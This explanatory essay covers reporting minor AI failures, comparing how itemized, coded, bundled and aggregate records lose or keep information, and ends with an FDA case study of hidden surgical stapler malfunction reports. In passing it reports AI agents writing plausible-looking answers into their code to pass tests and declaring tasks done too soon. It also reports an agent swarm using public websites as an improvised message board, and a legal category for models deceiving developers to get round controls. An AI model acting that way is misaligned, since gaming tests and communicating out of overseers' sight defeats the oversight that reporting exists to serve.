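# What aggregate reporting of minor AI failures can hide

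## What counts as a minor AI failure, and how can it be reported?

AI incident reporting means recording events in which an AI system failed or misbehaved, and passing those records to someone who can act on them, such as the company that built the system, a regulator, researchers or the public. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had incident reporting systems, but the practice is new in AI. When Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union required incident reporting for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since introduced requirements too.

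The laws concentrate on serious events, but most failures are small. A minor failure is a malfunction or misbehaviour that causes no serious harm when it happens, such as a wrong answer, a mislabelled photograph or an agent that edits a file it should have left alone. Because there are so many of these failures, companies and regulators have to decide how much to record about each one and who may read the record. Those decisions affect whether anybody notices when many small failures share a cause.

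### One failure, four records

Take an invented case. An online shop uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions, and the chatbot gives one customer the wrong rule on refunds. A support agent could write this up as an *itemized report*, which is one record for one event with an account of what happened:

> On 14 May a customer asked the chatbot, in Spanish, how long she had to return a lamp. The chatbot answered 60 days, but the limit has been 30 days since February. Our Spanish help page still lists the old limit of 60. The customer had planned to return the lamp in week six, but on day 28 she noticed the limit on her receipt and posted the lamp back in time, so she lost nothing.

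CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that a full report include the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. The agent's account contains little technical data, but it does include a probable cause that a colleague could check in a minute.

The shop might instead keep a *coded line record*, which is still one record for each event but has only category codes:

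| Date | Product | Problem code | Outcome code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Chatbot 4.2 | Wrong information: returns | No harm |

The coded record omits the receipt and the Spanish help page, and so loses the likely cause. "No harm" now covers both a customer who escaped a loss by luck and a customer who never meant to return anything. A field for language would have kept one clue, but someone would have had to add it before the failure happened. Real codes have similar limits. The AI Incident Database, a public archive that draws mostly on news coverage, has a field called "Harm nearly missed?". Its totals for 100 coded incidents show 41 with harm, 15 near misses and 44 "unclear/unknown".

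In a *bundled summary*, one report covers many similar events, with their number and a shared description:

> From April to June the chatbot misstated the returns policy in 212 conversations. In nearly all of them the customer suffered no loss.

A reader learns that the problem recurs, which they could not have learned from the lamp report alone. But nobody can now tell whether the errors all began in the same week, or how many of the conversations were in Spanish. If 205 of them were, the shop probably has an outdated web page that someone could correct in five minutes, but if only 20 were, the errors have another cause.

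Last comes the *aggregate count*, a total or rate for a period with no information on single events:

> Chatbot errors, second quarter: 3,480 (0.4% of conversations).

Refund errors are now counted in the same figure as misspelt names and broken links. They could triple by the next quarter without changing the total if enough broken links were fixed. Unlike the agent's account, though, the percentage relates the errors to the amount of use.

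### Must harm have occurred?

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, so the lamp case is one. Definitions differ on whether it is also an *incident*.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to actual harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which sets out the OECD's terms, defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm is an AI *hazard*, a category that includes near misses. Financial loss counts as harm to property. If the customer had missed the deadline, losing the price of one lamp would apparently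 have been enough for an incident, because the OECD has a separate category for serious incidents.

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, say that the database accepts a near miss, which it calls a "near harm", only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot's dangerous movement counts if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the abnormal movement and shuts itself down. By this test, the receipt is a reason to include the lamp case, while a filter inside the chatbot that blocked the wrong answer would have kept the case out. The editors also exclude "ordinary friction" and usually class a wrong answer that nobody relies on as an issue or a product error, so an editor could reasonably reject the lamp case. Because the database usually leaves out harms that the system itself prevented, it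 will hold few cases in which a built-in safeguard worked, and researchers can learn little from it about how often those safeguards were needed.

European Union law sets the bar much higher. The AI Act defines only a "serious incident", an incident or malfunction that brings about, directly or indirectly, at least one of these four outcomes:

- someone dies or suffers serious damage to their health;
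- a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is a *severity threshold*, a line below which no duty to report applies. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act does not define "incident" on its own and attaches no reporting duty to it. The guidance's examples of incidents or malfunctions include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. Such events become reportable only if they lead to one of the four outcomes. The guidance justifies the threshold as a way to spare authorities information they do not need to act on. But the first aim it gives for reporting is an early warning system for potentially harmful patterns. These aims conflict, because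 a pattern made up entirely of events below the threshold will not reach the authority through this channel.

An event can fall below the serious-incident line and still matter. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that a swarm of its AI agents had written to several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, and used them as an improvised message board. In *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, the consultant Hennis (2026) compared the episode with the Act's four outcomes and found that none clearly fitted. This is Hennis's own reading of the Act, and no regulator has ruled on it.

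*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions of AI incidents that policymakers use and finds that most centre on realised harm. California's law is a partial exception because it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, even if nobody has yet come to harm. The deception must materially raise catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. The paper also finds no widely adopted system for near misses in AI.

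Aviation adds to the confusion because it uses "incident" for the less serious event. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew put it out quickly and an accident if it burns them. Wei and Heim use "incident" for both near misses and harmful events, which is the most convenient sense for this subject because most of the events do no harm.

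### Detail and access

The four records of the lamp differ in *granularity*, which is how finely someone has recorded events. *Visibility* is a separate matter, namely who can read the records. Any level of detail can go with any level of access:

| | Few people can read it | Everyone can read it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fine detail** | The shop's internal file of itemized reports | An entry in the AI Incident Database, with the news reports attached |
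| **Coarse detail** | A quarterly total that the shop sends to a regulator in confidence | An error rate on the shop's website |

Visibility has intermediate settings too, since a regulator or a group of vetted researchers may see what the public cannot.

A company that "only reports in aggregate" may keep detailed files and publish a total, or it may never have kept anything more detailed than the total. These situations call for different remedies. A regulator with the right powers can demand a secret file years later, but if the support agent never wrote down that the customer was using Spanish, that fact may be lost for good.

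Privacy gives companies a defensible reason to hold back on both. A detailed report of a chatbot failure may contain a customer's own words, and removing the name does not fully protect the customer. Sidhu and colleagues cite studies in which sensitive information could still be recovered from anonymised data. This risk is a reason to restrict who reads the full record. It can also be a reason to collect less information, though that makes the cause of a failure harder to trace later.

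### One fault in a thousand conversations

Suppose the stale help page misleads a thousand customers before anyone corrects it. It is not obvious whether the shop should count one fault or a thousand wrong answers. If the fault lay in the chatbot itself, and its maker had sold it to forty shops, forty would also be a defensible count. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems. They ask whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many, and how to count a harm that one model causes across many people or deployments.

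By 2022, the AI Incident Database held more than 300 incidents, built from more than 2,000 reports, and its editors had a growing queue of submissions that did not fit its rules. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, discussed a hard case from that queue. The editors had received at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians, but none of a specific misidentification, so under the existing rules they had no incident to enter. If someone began to report every misidentification, however, the editors would be overwhelmed, because each new incident takes time to edit and classify.

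They sorted the material into different kinds of record. An *incident* is an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. An *issue* is an alleged harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. They took this distinction from computer security, where a public catalogue lists known software weaknesses whether or not anyone has exploited them. A *variant* is a further incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same system as one already on file. Each variant takes the original incident's number, followed by a point and its own number, so the seventeenth variant of incident 900 would be 900.17.

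In the shop example, an engineer who spots the stale page before any customer does has found an issue. The first refund a customer loses because of the page is an incident, and later lost refunds are variants. If three newspapers cover the story, the editors attach three reports to the one incident. A variant is in effect a member of a bundle that keeps its own number, so an investigator can take the bundle apart later.

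The scheme still leaves room for judgement. Atherton and McGregor allow editors to open a new incident for a repeated event when adding it to the existing incident would hide different actors, places or institutional responses. They also warn editors not to create a separate record for every post or transaction in a campaign. Two careful editors could therefore count different numbers of incidents from the same events.

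A minor failure does not become an incident in this database just because it happens often. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a chatbot outage that thousands of users report, which is excluded unless someone documents a consequence beyond inconvenience. The OECD paper says an accumulation of smaller incidents could lead to a serious one, which is compatible with this rule because each of those smaller incidents involves some actual harm. Under the OECD's wording, a thousand lost refunds could add up to a serious incident, but a thousand wrong answers that nobody acted on would not, even though the same fault may have caused both.

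### Why a count is not a rate

Even with an agreed unit, a number of reports does not reveal how often a system fails. It is the product of three quantities:

reports = uses × failures per use × share of failures that someone reports

The number of uses is the *denominator* of the failure rate. A shop with 300 errors in 100,000 conversations has a lower rate (0.3%) than a shop with 100 errors in 10,000 (1%), but the first shop would look worse in a list of raw totals.

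The share of errors that someone reports is harder to determine. Suppose customers report 5% of the first shop's 300 errors, or 15. If a newspaper then runs a story about the chatbot and customers start reporting 20%, the shop receives 60 reports, although the chatbot hasn't changed. Even if the shop had halved its errors in the meantime, it would receive 30 reports, twice as many as before. McGregor similarly treated the number of published reports about an incident as a proxy for interest in it when the AI Incident Database began. The crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX already had 18 reports under a single incident number, and McGregor expected thousands once the public could submit them.

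Reporting systems can capture most incidents. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that the US aviation regulator's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Minor AI failures can be harder to notice than bird strikes, which often leave a mark that a pilot or mechanic can see. A customer who believes a wrong refund rule from an AI may never find out that there was something to report. Automated monitoring only partly solves this problem. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents, and that figure leaves out failures that neither noticed.

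Public archives are also biased. Atherton and McGregor expect their archive to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language coverage, and to under-represent harms inside private organisations or in routine administration. A company can have a high count because it sells many products, or because editors merged two entries for it. They therefore warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible denominator. Later processing does not remove the bias. MIT's tracker uses a language model to score the severity of incidents from the same database, so its scores cover only what people submitted.

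Totals leave out a lot, but they are useful because nobody can carefully read 3,480 written accounts every quarter, and most of the accounts would repeat one another. A total with a sound denominator can also show whether a system is getting better or worse, which no single account can. It also doesn't expose any customer's conversation.

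## What information does a summary lose?

Suppose a company has sold its chatbot to fifty shops, and each shop normally records about 20 minor failures a quarter. A faulty update raises the count at one shop to 60, while the other forty-nine stay at 20. The company's total goes from 1,000 to 1,040. Few people would investigate a 4% rise, but a table with one row per shop would show that failures at one shop had tripled.

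### Where the failures happened

Whether a rise deserves attention depends on how much the numbers vary by chance. The usual starting point is the *Poisson assumption*, which is that failures happen independently of one another and at a steady average rate. If it holds, the standard deviation of a count (the typical size of its chance swings) is the square root of the expected count:

- for the total, 40 / √1,000 ≈ 40 / 31.6 ≈ 1.3 standard deviations
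- for the one shop, 40 / √20 ≈ 40 / 4.5 ≈ 8.9 standard deviations

Suppose fifty shops each average 20 failures a quarter, and one of them rises to 60. The total rises from 1,000 to 1,040, but chance alone would lift it that high or higher in about one quarter in ten. Chance would practically never lift a single shop from 20 to 60. The total includes the chance variation of all fifty shops, so the same 40 extra failures are about seven times smaller relative to that variation than they are in the shop's own count (√50 ≈ 7.1).

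If the fault persists, the total will eventually show it, because the extra failures accumulate faster than the noise. The combined totals would take six quarters to reach three standard deviations above normal.

Totals can be divided by product setting as well as by customer. After the release of GPT-5.1 in late 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its verbal tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%, but the overall level did not look especially alarming. Months later, staff divided the mentions by users' chosen personality setting. The "Nerdy" setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so it had roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. This led staff to a training reward that favoured metaphors about creatures. OpenAI concluded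 that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to responses outside that setting, which contained the remaining third of the mentions.

An average can also match the experience of very few people. In August 2025, a routing error at the AI company Anthropic began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the error affected at most 0.18% of requests through Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% through Google's, but that about 30% of the people using the coding tool Claude Code had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so all of these percentages understate how badly some users were affected.

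### The cost of looking closely

The calculation for the fifty shops depends on the Poisson assumption, which AI failures often violate. One stale help page can mislead a hundred customers, and a customer who gets a bad answer may ask again three times. Failures then come in clumps, and the counts vary more than the square root of the expected count implies, which statisticians call *overdispersion*. If the variance is four times what the Poisson assumption implies, the standard deviation doubles, and the bad shop's rise shrinks from 8.9 standard deviations to 4.5.

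The clumping may be hard to see in the individual records. In *The effect of data aggregation on dispersion estimates in count data models*, Errington, Einbeck and colleagues (2021) analysed markers of DNA damage in 233,220 irradiated blood cells on 116 microscope slides. The variance was only 1.2 times the Poisson figure for individual cells, but 148 times for slide totals. Cells on the same slide were slightly alike, and the effect added up over about 2,000 cells per slide. Their estimate of how damage rises with dose was about eleven times less precise than the cell-by-cell analysis had implied. For the chatbot's maker, past quarters at the same shops are a safer guide to normal variation than the square root of the count.

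Even when the Poisson assumption holds, separate rows produce false alarms. If the maker investigates any shop that is at least two standard deviations above normal, the threshold is 29 failures. A healthy shop will reach it in about 3.4% of quarters, so fifty healthy shops will produce an average of 1.7 false alarms a quarter. With the overdispersion just described, the average would be about eight. This is the problem of *multiple testing*, in which some results look unusual by chance because there are so many comparisons.

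The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold for an alarm. The control charts that factories use to monitor quality usually raise an alarm at three standard deviations. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) gives the chance of a false alarm at that threshold as 0.003 for each point, if the data follow a normal distribution. The fifty shops would then produce a false alarm about once in two years.

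The *Bonferroni correction* sets the bar according to the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a quarter to 5%, the maker allows each shop a 5% / 50 = 0.1% chance of a false alarm, which puts the bar at 36 failures. The shop with 60 is well above that. But a shop whose underlying rate has risen by half, from 20 to 30, would reach 36 in only about one in six quarters, compared with three in five for the old bar of 29.

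The *Benjamini-Hochberg method* is less strict. It ranks the rows from most to least surprising and compares the first row's p-value with 1/50 of a chosen probability, the second's with 2/50, and so on. It then finds the last row whose p-value is at or below its limit, and that row and every row above it become alarms. This limits the expected share of alarms that are false, and it misses fewer real problems when several shops have one.

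The maker can also wait for a second alarm before acting. Even with the threshold at 29, two false alarms in a row at the same shop would happen only about once in four years across all fifty shops. But waiting allows another quarter of failures before anyone acts.

*Dynamic early identification of hip replacement implants with high revision rates* (Begun, MacGregor and colleagues, 2020) combines several of these remedies. The study used British records from 2004 to 2012 to reconstruct what quarterly checks of 236 types of hip socket would have shown. Its method added up each type's deviations from the expected rate of repeat surgery, so that a small but persistent excess would eventually stand out, and then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Most sockets that set off an alarm did so only once or twice, and often very few patients had received them. Three sockets set off alarms repeatedly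 for a year or more. One of these, the DePuy ASR, set off its first alarm in the last quarter of 2009, and the national registry issued its own notice in April 2010. The method missed another poorly performing socket that only 192 patients had received.

An alarm of this kind is a *signal*, a pattern that suggests a new or changed hazard and deserves investigation. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* points out that a signal in hospital data does not necessarily mean that performance has deteriorated, and that investigators should first check the data for errors. Drug regulators face the same difficulty with disproportionality statistics, which test whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug.

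### When use shifts to easier tasks

A known denominator does not always rescue a total. Suppose a chatbot handles simple questions, which it seldom gets wrong, and disputes, which it often does:

| | Simple questions | Disputes | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First quarter** | 500 failures in 50,000 (1.0%) | 2,500 in 50,000 (5.0%) | 3,000 in 100,000 (3.0%) |
| **Second quarter** | 1,080 failures in 90,000 (1.2%) | 600 in 10,000 (6.0%) | 1,680 in 100,000 (1.7%) |

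The chatbot has become a fifth worse at both tasks, yet its overall failure rate has fallen by almost half because most of the disputes, which it fails at more often, have gone elsewhere. Customers may have given up on the chatbot and telephoned instead. This kind of reversal is called *Simpson's paradox*. A company could publish the 1.7% figure in the honest belief that its chatbot had improved.

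The remedy is to hold the mix of tasks constant. If the second quarter had included as many disputes as the first, its failure rates would have produced 600 + 3,000 = 3,600 failures, or 3.6%. Readers can calculate this from the two middle columns but not from the last column alone.

The mix of roads can greatly affect a crash rate, because motorways are safer per mile than city streets. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) re-examined one carmaker's quarterly crash rates. Cars using its more advanced driver assistance appeared to crash 43% less often than cars using a simpler version, but the difference fell to 10% after Goodall adjusted for the share of driving on motorways. Researchers at the driverless-car company Waymo (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) have calculated human crash rates for several US urban areas in a form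 that allows such adjustments, separating motorways from surface streets and dividing crashes by severity and type.

### When the failures happened

A quarterly count is the same whether 60 failures were spread over three months or began on the afternoon of an update. Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests in early August. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company balanced traffic between servers made the error worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Anthropic did not immediately connect the change with the spike in complaints, even though it had the dates, and nobody could have connected them from a quarterly total alone.

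Waiting for a period to end also delays detection. *Multivariate Time-Between-Events Monitoring* (2019) notes this delay in every method that counts events over fixed intervals. A shop with 20 failures a quarter averages one every four or five days. If failures were independent, five in one day would happen by chance somewhere among the fifty shops about once in fifteen years, so a daily record could justify an alarm that evening.

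The reporting calendar adds its own delay. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of medical devices to report a malfunction that would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody came to harm. They normally have 30 days. FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program for Manufacturers* (2017) proposed quarterly summaries for many of these malfunctions, with exceptions for urgent and new problems, and FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting (VMSR) Program for Manufacturers* (2024) keeps the quarterly schedule. For the first quarter of an ordinary year the deadlines compare as follows:

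| Manufacturer learns of the fault | Individual report due | Quarterly summary due | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 31 January | 30 April | 89 days |
| 15 February | 17 March | 30 April | 44 days |
| 31 March | 30 April | 30 April | None |

A fault that a company notices on New Year's Day may not reach the regulator until 119 days later. If faults turn up evenly through the quarter and companies use all the time they have, the average wait is about 75 days.

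An AI product can change several times before a summary is due. Between 4 March and 16 April 2026, Anthropic made three separate changes that worsened Claude Code, and it had reversed or fixed them all by 20 April. On the FDA's reporting schedule, summaries covering the first two changes would have been due on 30 April, and a summary covering the third at the end of July.

### Which problems occurred together

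Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, and that together "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation". One reduced how much the model reasoned by default, another contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and the last told the model to be brief. The first two were both in force from 26 March to 7 April, and the last was made on 16 April. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that a user had left idle for over an hour, but a count of complaints about forgetfulness would have mixed those sessions with all the others. Anthropic credits the users who sent in feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples with enabling it to find the causes.

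Separate totals for each feature do not show how often the features occur together. Suppose that of 100 chatbot errors, 50 were in Spanish and 50 were in the mobile app. The number that were both could be anything from 0 to 50. An overlap of 50 would strongly suggest a problem with the Spanish version of the app, while an overlap of 25 would be expected if language and app were unrelated.

The FDA considered a similar problem in 2017. In its example, a manufacturer has 100 malfunctions, of which 70 involve problem A and 50 involve problem B. A separate summary for each problem would appear to cover 120 events, so the agency proposed three summaries, covering the 50 events with A alone, the 30 with B alone and the 20 with both.

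This works for two problems, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 combinations. When Begun and colleagues moved from 236 sockets to 1,178 pairings of a socket with the ball that fits into it, they were less successful at finding bad ones. Their data contained 3,431 repeat operations, an average of about three per pairing. With so few events in each combination, an investigator may learn more by reading the accounts of individual events than by running statistical tests on the counts.

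### What came first

The FDA had previously let some manufacturers submit spreadsheets made up mainly of event codes. It thought its own staff could understand these because manufacturers had described the types of events when they applied for permission, but the public had only the codes. In its 2017 proposal, the FDA gave the example of a record with codes for "corrosion" and "electrical issue". The corrosion might have caused the electrical issue, or the reverse, or the relationship might be unknown. An engineer trying to prevent the next failure would look for a leaking seal in the first case and a stray current in the second. The manufacturer could explain which problem caused the other in a single sentence of narrative, if it knew.

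Order matters even more for AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) searches 2,518 agent runs for the first mistake in each. Tool and environment faults, such as missing software, fell from 14% early in a run to about 3% late. Other faults appeared only late, such as an agent declaring the job done too soon or never checking its work. A company would fix the setup to address the first kind and add a check at the end to address the second, but both may be counted as "task failed".

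Even "failed" and "passed" can be misleading. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes tests that scored a model's refusal to attempt a task as an inability to do it. It also describes customer-service agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount, an error that costs far more than an unanswered question. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that some agents had written plausible-looking answers directly into their code to pass the tests, and a count of failures would not include those runs.

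### Cases that fit no category

Suppose the chatbot tells one customer another customer's address. If the form has no code for this, a clerk might choose "wrong information" or "other", and the quarterly total rises from 3,480 to 3,481. None of the statistical remedies above can catch this, because they rely on patterns across many reports, so somebody has to read the report and notice that it is unusual.

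Categories from an older technology are particularly likely to miss details of AI failures. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines 943 reports about AI devices in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of medical device reports, which classifies each event as a malfunction, an injury or a death. Manufacturers had classified two events as deaths, but in both accounts the family or the company said that the device was not responsible. A heart scan that wrongly appeared normal counted as an injury caused by the device, although the manufacturer later blamed a human analyst. Two reports about a patient-monitoring system had the mild label "malfunction", but according to the narratives, the system had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

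Serious events can also be filed under less serious categories. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* cites an analysis which found that nearly a quarter of device-related deaths in MAUDE were filed under "injury", "malfunction" or "other". A count of only the "death" category would have missed them.

Itemized reports preserve details only if people fill them in. Babic and colleagues found that none of the 943 reports gave an event location and 32% gave no event date. Although the FDA had a separate record for each event, a researcher could not have used these fields to tell whether an AI device failed more often in one kind of clinic.

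### What a total keeps

Some failures can be seen only when many cases are counted together. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients. If one patient turns out to be healthy, the device hasn't necessarily failed, because about one in five patients with that estimate should be healthy. If 70 turn out to be healthy, the device is badly miscalibrated, but no report about a single patient could have shown it.

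Adding up counts may also lose nothing that matters for the question at hand. Under the Poisson assumption, if fifty shops share the same failure rate, their total contains all the information about that rate that is in the fifty counts. Errington and colleagues set out the proof, which shows that the probability of the data depends on the rate only through the sum, so the separate counts don't make the estimate more precise. The total can't show whether the shops share a rate, so someone needs to check the separate counts from time to time.

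Totals are best at revealing slow, general changes. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) compares adding up data over longer periods to a filter that removes short-term swings and reveals the long-term trend. Adding up failures across shops also makes a general change easier to see. If a new version of the chatbot were slightly worse everywhere, each shop might go from 20 failures to 22. No shop would notice, since the rise is less than half a standard deviation. But the total would go from 1,000 to 1,100, a rise of 3.2 standard deviations, which is unlikely to be luck. If the maker also knows that the number and mix of conversations have stayed the same, it can conclude that the failure rate has risen by about a tenth.

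## How were surgical stapler malfunctions kept from public view?

A surgical stapler clamps tissue inside the body, drives rows of staples into it and cuts between the rows. If it jams, the surgeon may lose a few minutes, or the patient may bleed to death. In the early 2000s the FDA began letting some manufacturers report stapler malfunctions to an internal database, and one of the largest did so until 2017. The agency received a record of each event, but surgeons who searched MAUDE, its public database, could not see these records, and few knew they existed.

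### Too many reports that looked the same

The scheme began as a way to cut paperwork. Larry Kessler, who ran the FDA office that monitored devices already on sale, described its origins in a March 2019 Kaiser Health News investigation, *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*. After scandals over under-reporting led to criminal penalties for device companies, about 15 reviewers were soon receiving thousands of reports a month. Many reports were so similar that Kessler called reading them one by one "mind-numbing".

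In July 1997 Kessler wrote to the makers of 12 types of device, including catheters, breast implants, pacemaker electrodes and mechanical heart valves. The list did not include staplers. Under the FDA's *Summary Reporting Approval for Adverse Events* (1997), these companies could send a table every quarter instead of individual reports. Kessler argued that the agency had known about the events for years and could monitor them effectively from the tables. *Some Manufacturers to Replace MDRs with Summary Reports* (1997), an article in the trade magazine MD+DI, reported that the change could eliminate up to 27,000 reports a year, or 1,800 for each of 15 reviewers. Companies would also save time, since the FDA estimated that each form took about an hour to complete and an industry association said it could take five.

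The exemption had limits. Companies still had to send individual reports of deaths (except with certain heart valves), fires, explosions and single events that seriously injured several people. They also had to report anything "unusual, unique or uncommon" individually, but the manufacturer decided what was unusual. High-risk devices did not qualify for the exemption until they had been on the market for two years. Companies had to investigate every complaint and keep a file on it, and the FDA could demand a full report on any event.

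In the 1997 tables, manufacturers gave aggregate counts for each model of deaths, serious injuries, malfunctions and the number of times each problem code had occurred. Device problems and patient problems had separate totals, so if a catheter had 40 leaks and 12 infections in a quarter, a reviewer could not tell from the table whether the infections had followed the leaks.

The FDA soon asked for more detail. From October 1999 it wanted one line for each event, as the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* (2000) explains, so a company with 25 events sent 25 lines. Each line contained:

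- the number of the complaint in the company's own files;
- the device model;
- a letter for death, injury or malfunction;
- the date on which the company learned of the event;
- codes for the device problem, the patient problem, the results of any evaluation and the company's conclusion.

These were coded line records, like the second version of the lamp complaint. A reviewer could now see which malfunction went with which injury and use the complaint number to request the full file. But a company could close a case with a code meaning it already knew of the problem and would not evaluate the device. That saved work when the company was right, but a new fault that resembled an old one could pass without anyone examining it.

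### How the programme dropped out of sight

The FDA was open about its Alternative Summary Reporting programme at first. Kessler's letter was on the agency's website, and the FDA's *Annual Report 2000* (2000) mentioned that 38 manufacturers were taking part. The programme added staplers later. In *CDRH To Start New Year By Expanding Alternative Summary Reporting*, an article in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet, officials predicted that stapler and ventilator malfunctions would become eligible in early 2001. Kessler said staplers were an easy choice because there were so many malfunctions.

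Companies filed 431,000 of these reports in 2014 and 481,000 in 2017. The FDA told Kaiser Health News that the programme had covered "about 100" devices over the years but declined to provide a complete list. That number may refer to exemptions rather than types of device, since Jeff Shuren, the director of the FDA's device centre, later gave a total of 108 exemptions for individual manufacturers. Kessler remembered a public list of exempted devices when the programme launched and was surprised that there was no longer one.

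Many people whose work depended on MAUDE had never heard of the programme. They included an engineer who advised hospitals on which devices to buy, another who investigated deaths of pacemaker patients, and experts at the ECRI Institute, a nonprofit that specialises in device safety. Robert Califf, who led the FDA until 2017, had not heard of it either. His successor, Scott Gottlieb, told Kaiser Health News that he "wasn't aware of the full scope" of the reports missing from MAUDE.

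What someone could learn about an exempted malfunction depended on where they worked:

| Reader | What they could see |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer | Its complaint file, including any investigation |
| The FDA | One line of codes, with the complaint number |
| Surgeons and the public | Nothing until 2017, then a quarterly total |

The total became public in 2017, when the FDA revoked most of the exemptions and required the companies that still had one to file a "companion" report in MAUDE. Anyone who wanted more information could make a freedom of information request, which could take up to two years.

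According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the agency did not publish the reports because their format was incompatible with MAUDE. This is a weak reason, because the FDA posted them as separate spreadsheets in 2019. Privacy would not have been much of an obstacle either, since the spreadsheets have no column for a patient's name, age or sex, and no narrative that could identify anyone.

### What surgeons could find out

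In 2004 S. Lori Brown, then an FDA official, published an article with E. K. Woo in the *Journal of the American College of Surgeons* on deaths and other events involving staplers. Kaiser Health News reports that Brown found more than 5,100 stapler malfunctions or injuries in the first 28 months of filings to the internal database. She also counted 112 deaths in public reports from 1994 to 2001 and called them a "reason for concern". The article was one of the few public documents in which anyone from the FDA mentioned the programme.

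A few years later a stapler locked up while Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon in Pittsburgh, was helping to remove an appendix. He looked in MAUDE for similar cases and found nothing. He and two colleagues then sent a questionnaire to the directors of 124 training programmes in minimally invasive surgery, and 44 replied. *The unacknowledged incidence of laparoscopic stapler malfunction* (Kwazneski, Six and Stahlfeld, 2013) reports that 86% of those who replied had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had, and 27% said it had happened three or more times. A quarter had needed to change the operation significantly. Thirty per cent had contacted the manufacturer and received no helpful answer.

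Surgeons who had seen a stapler fail were probably more likely to reply. But even if none of the 80 directors who did not reply knew of a case, about 31% of all 124 would have known of one. The survey also cannot show how often staplers fail, because even a low failure rate would eventually give most surgeons a bad experience. If a stapler malfunctions in 1.8% of patients, a surgeon who operates on 100 patients has an 84% chance of at least one malfunction. In a conference version of the paper, Kwazneski and colleagues concluded that no reporting system accurately documented the true incidence of malfunctions.

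Kwazneski and his colleagues cited the article by Brown and Woo, one of the few papers that mentioned the internal database. Yet Kwazneski did not know that stapler makers had an exemption until reporters told him. He said that it "seemed like a cover-up".

### Reconciling the stapler counts

The published totals for staplers appear to contradict one another:

| Events | Period | What the figure covers |
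|---|---|---|
| 84 | 2016 | Public reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions |
| Nearly 10,000 | 2016 | Stapler malfunctions in the internal database |
| Over 41,000 | January 2011 to March 2018 | Individual public reports on staplers and staples |
| About 110,000 | 2011 to 2018 | All reports on staplers and staples, public and internal |
| Over 56,000 | 2011 to 2018 | The internal part of the 110,000 |

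By the 2016 figures, more than 99% of the malfunctions were hidden. For 2011 to 2018, the hidden share was just over half, according to totals in Kaiser Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*.

Most of the difference comes from how reports are coded. MAUDE has one product code for "stapler" and another for "staple", and companies can file the same failure under either. For *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2019), the FDA searched both codes and found that most of its 41,000 reports were under "staple". It believed that the stapler caused many of these failures, since a staple seldom forms properly unless the stapler works. The 41,000 reports average about 5,700 a year, but the 84 reports for 2016 apparently cover staplers alone. A surgeon who searched only for "stapler" would have missed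 thousands of public reports.

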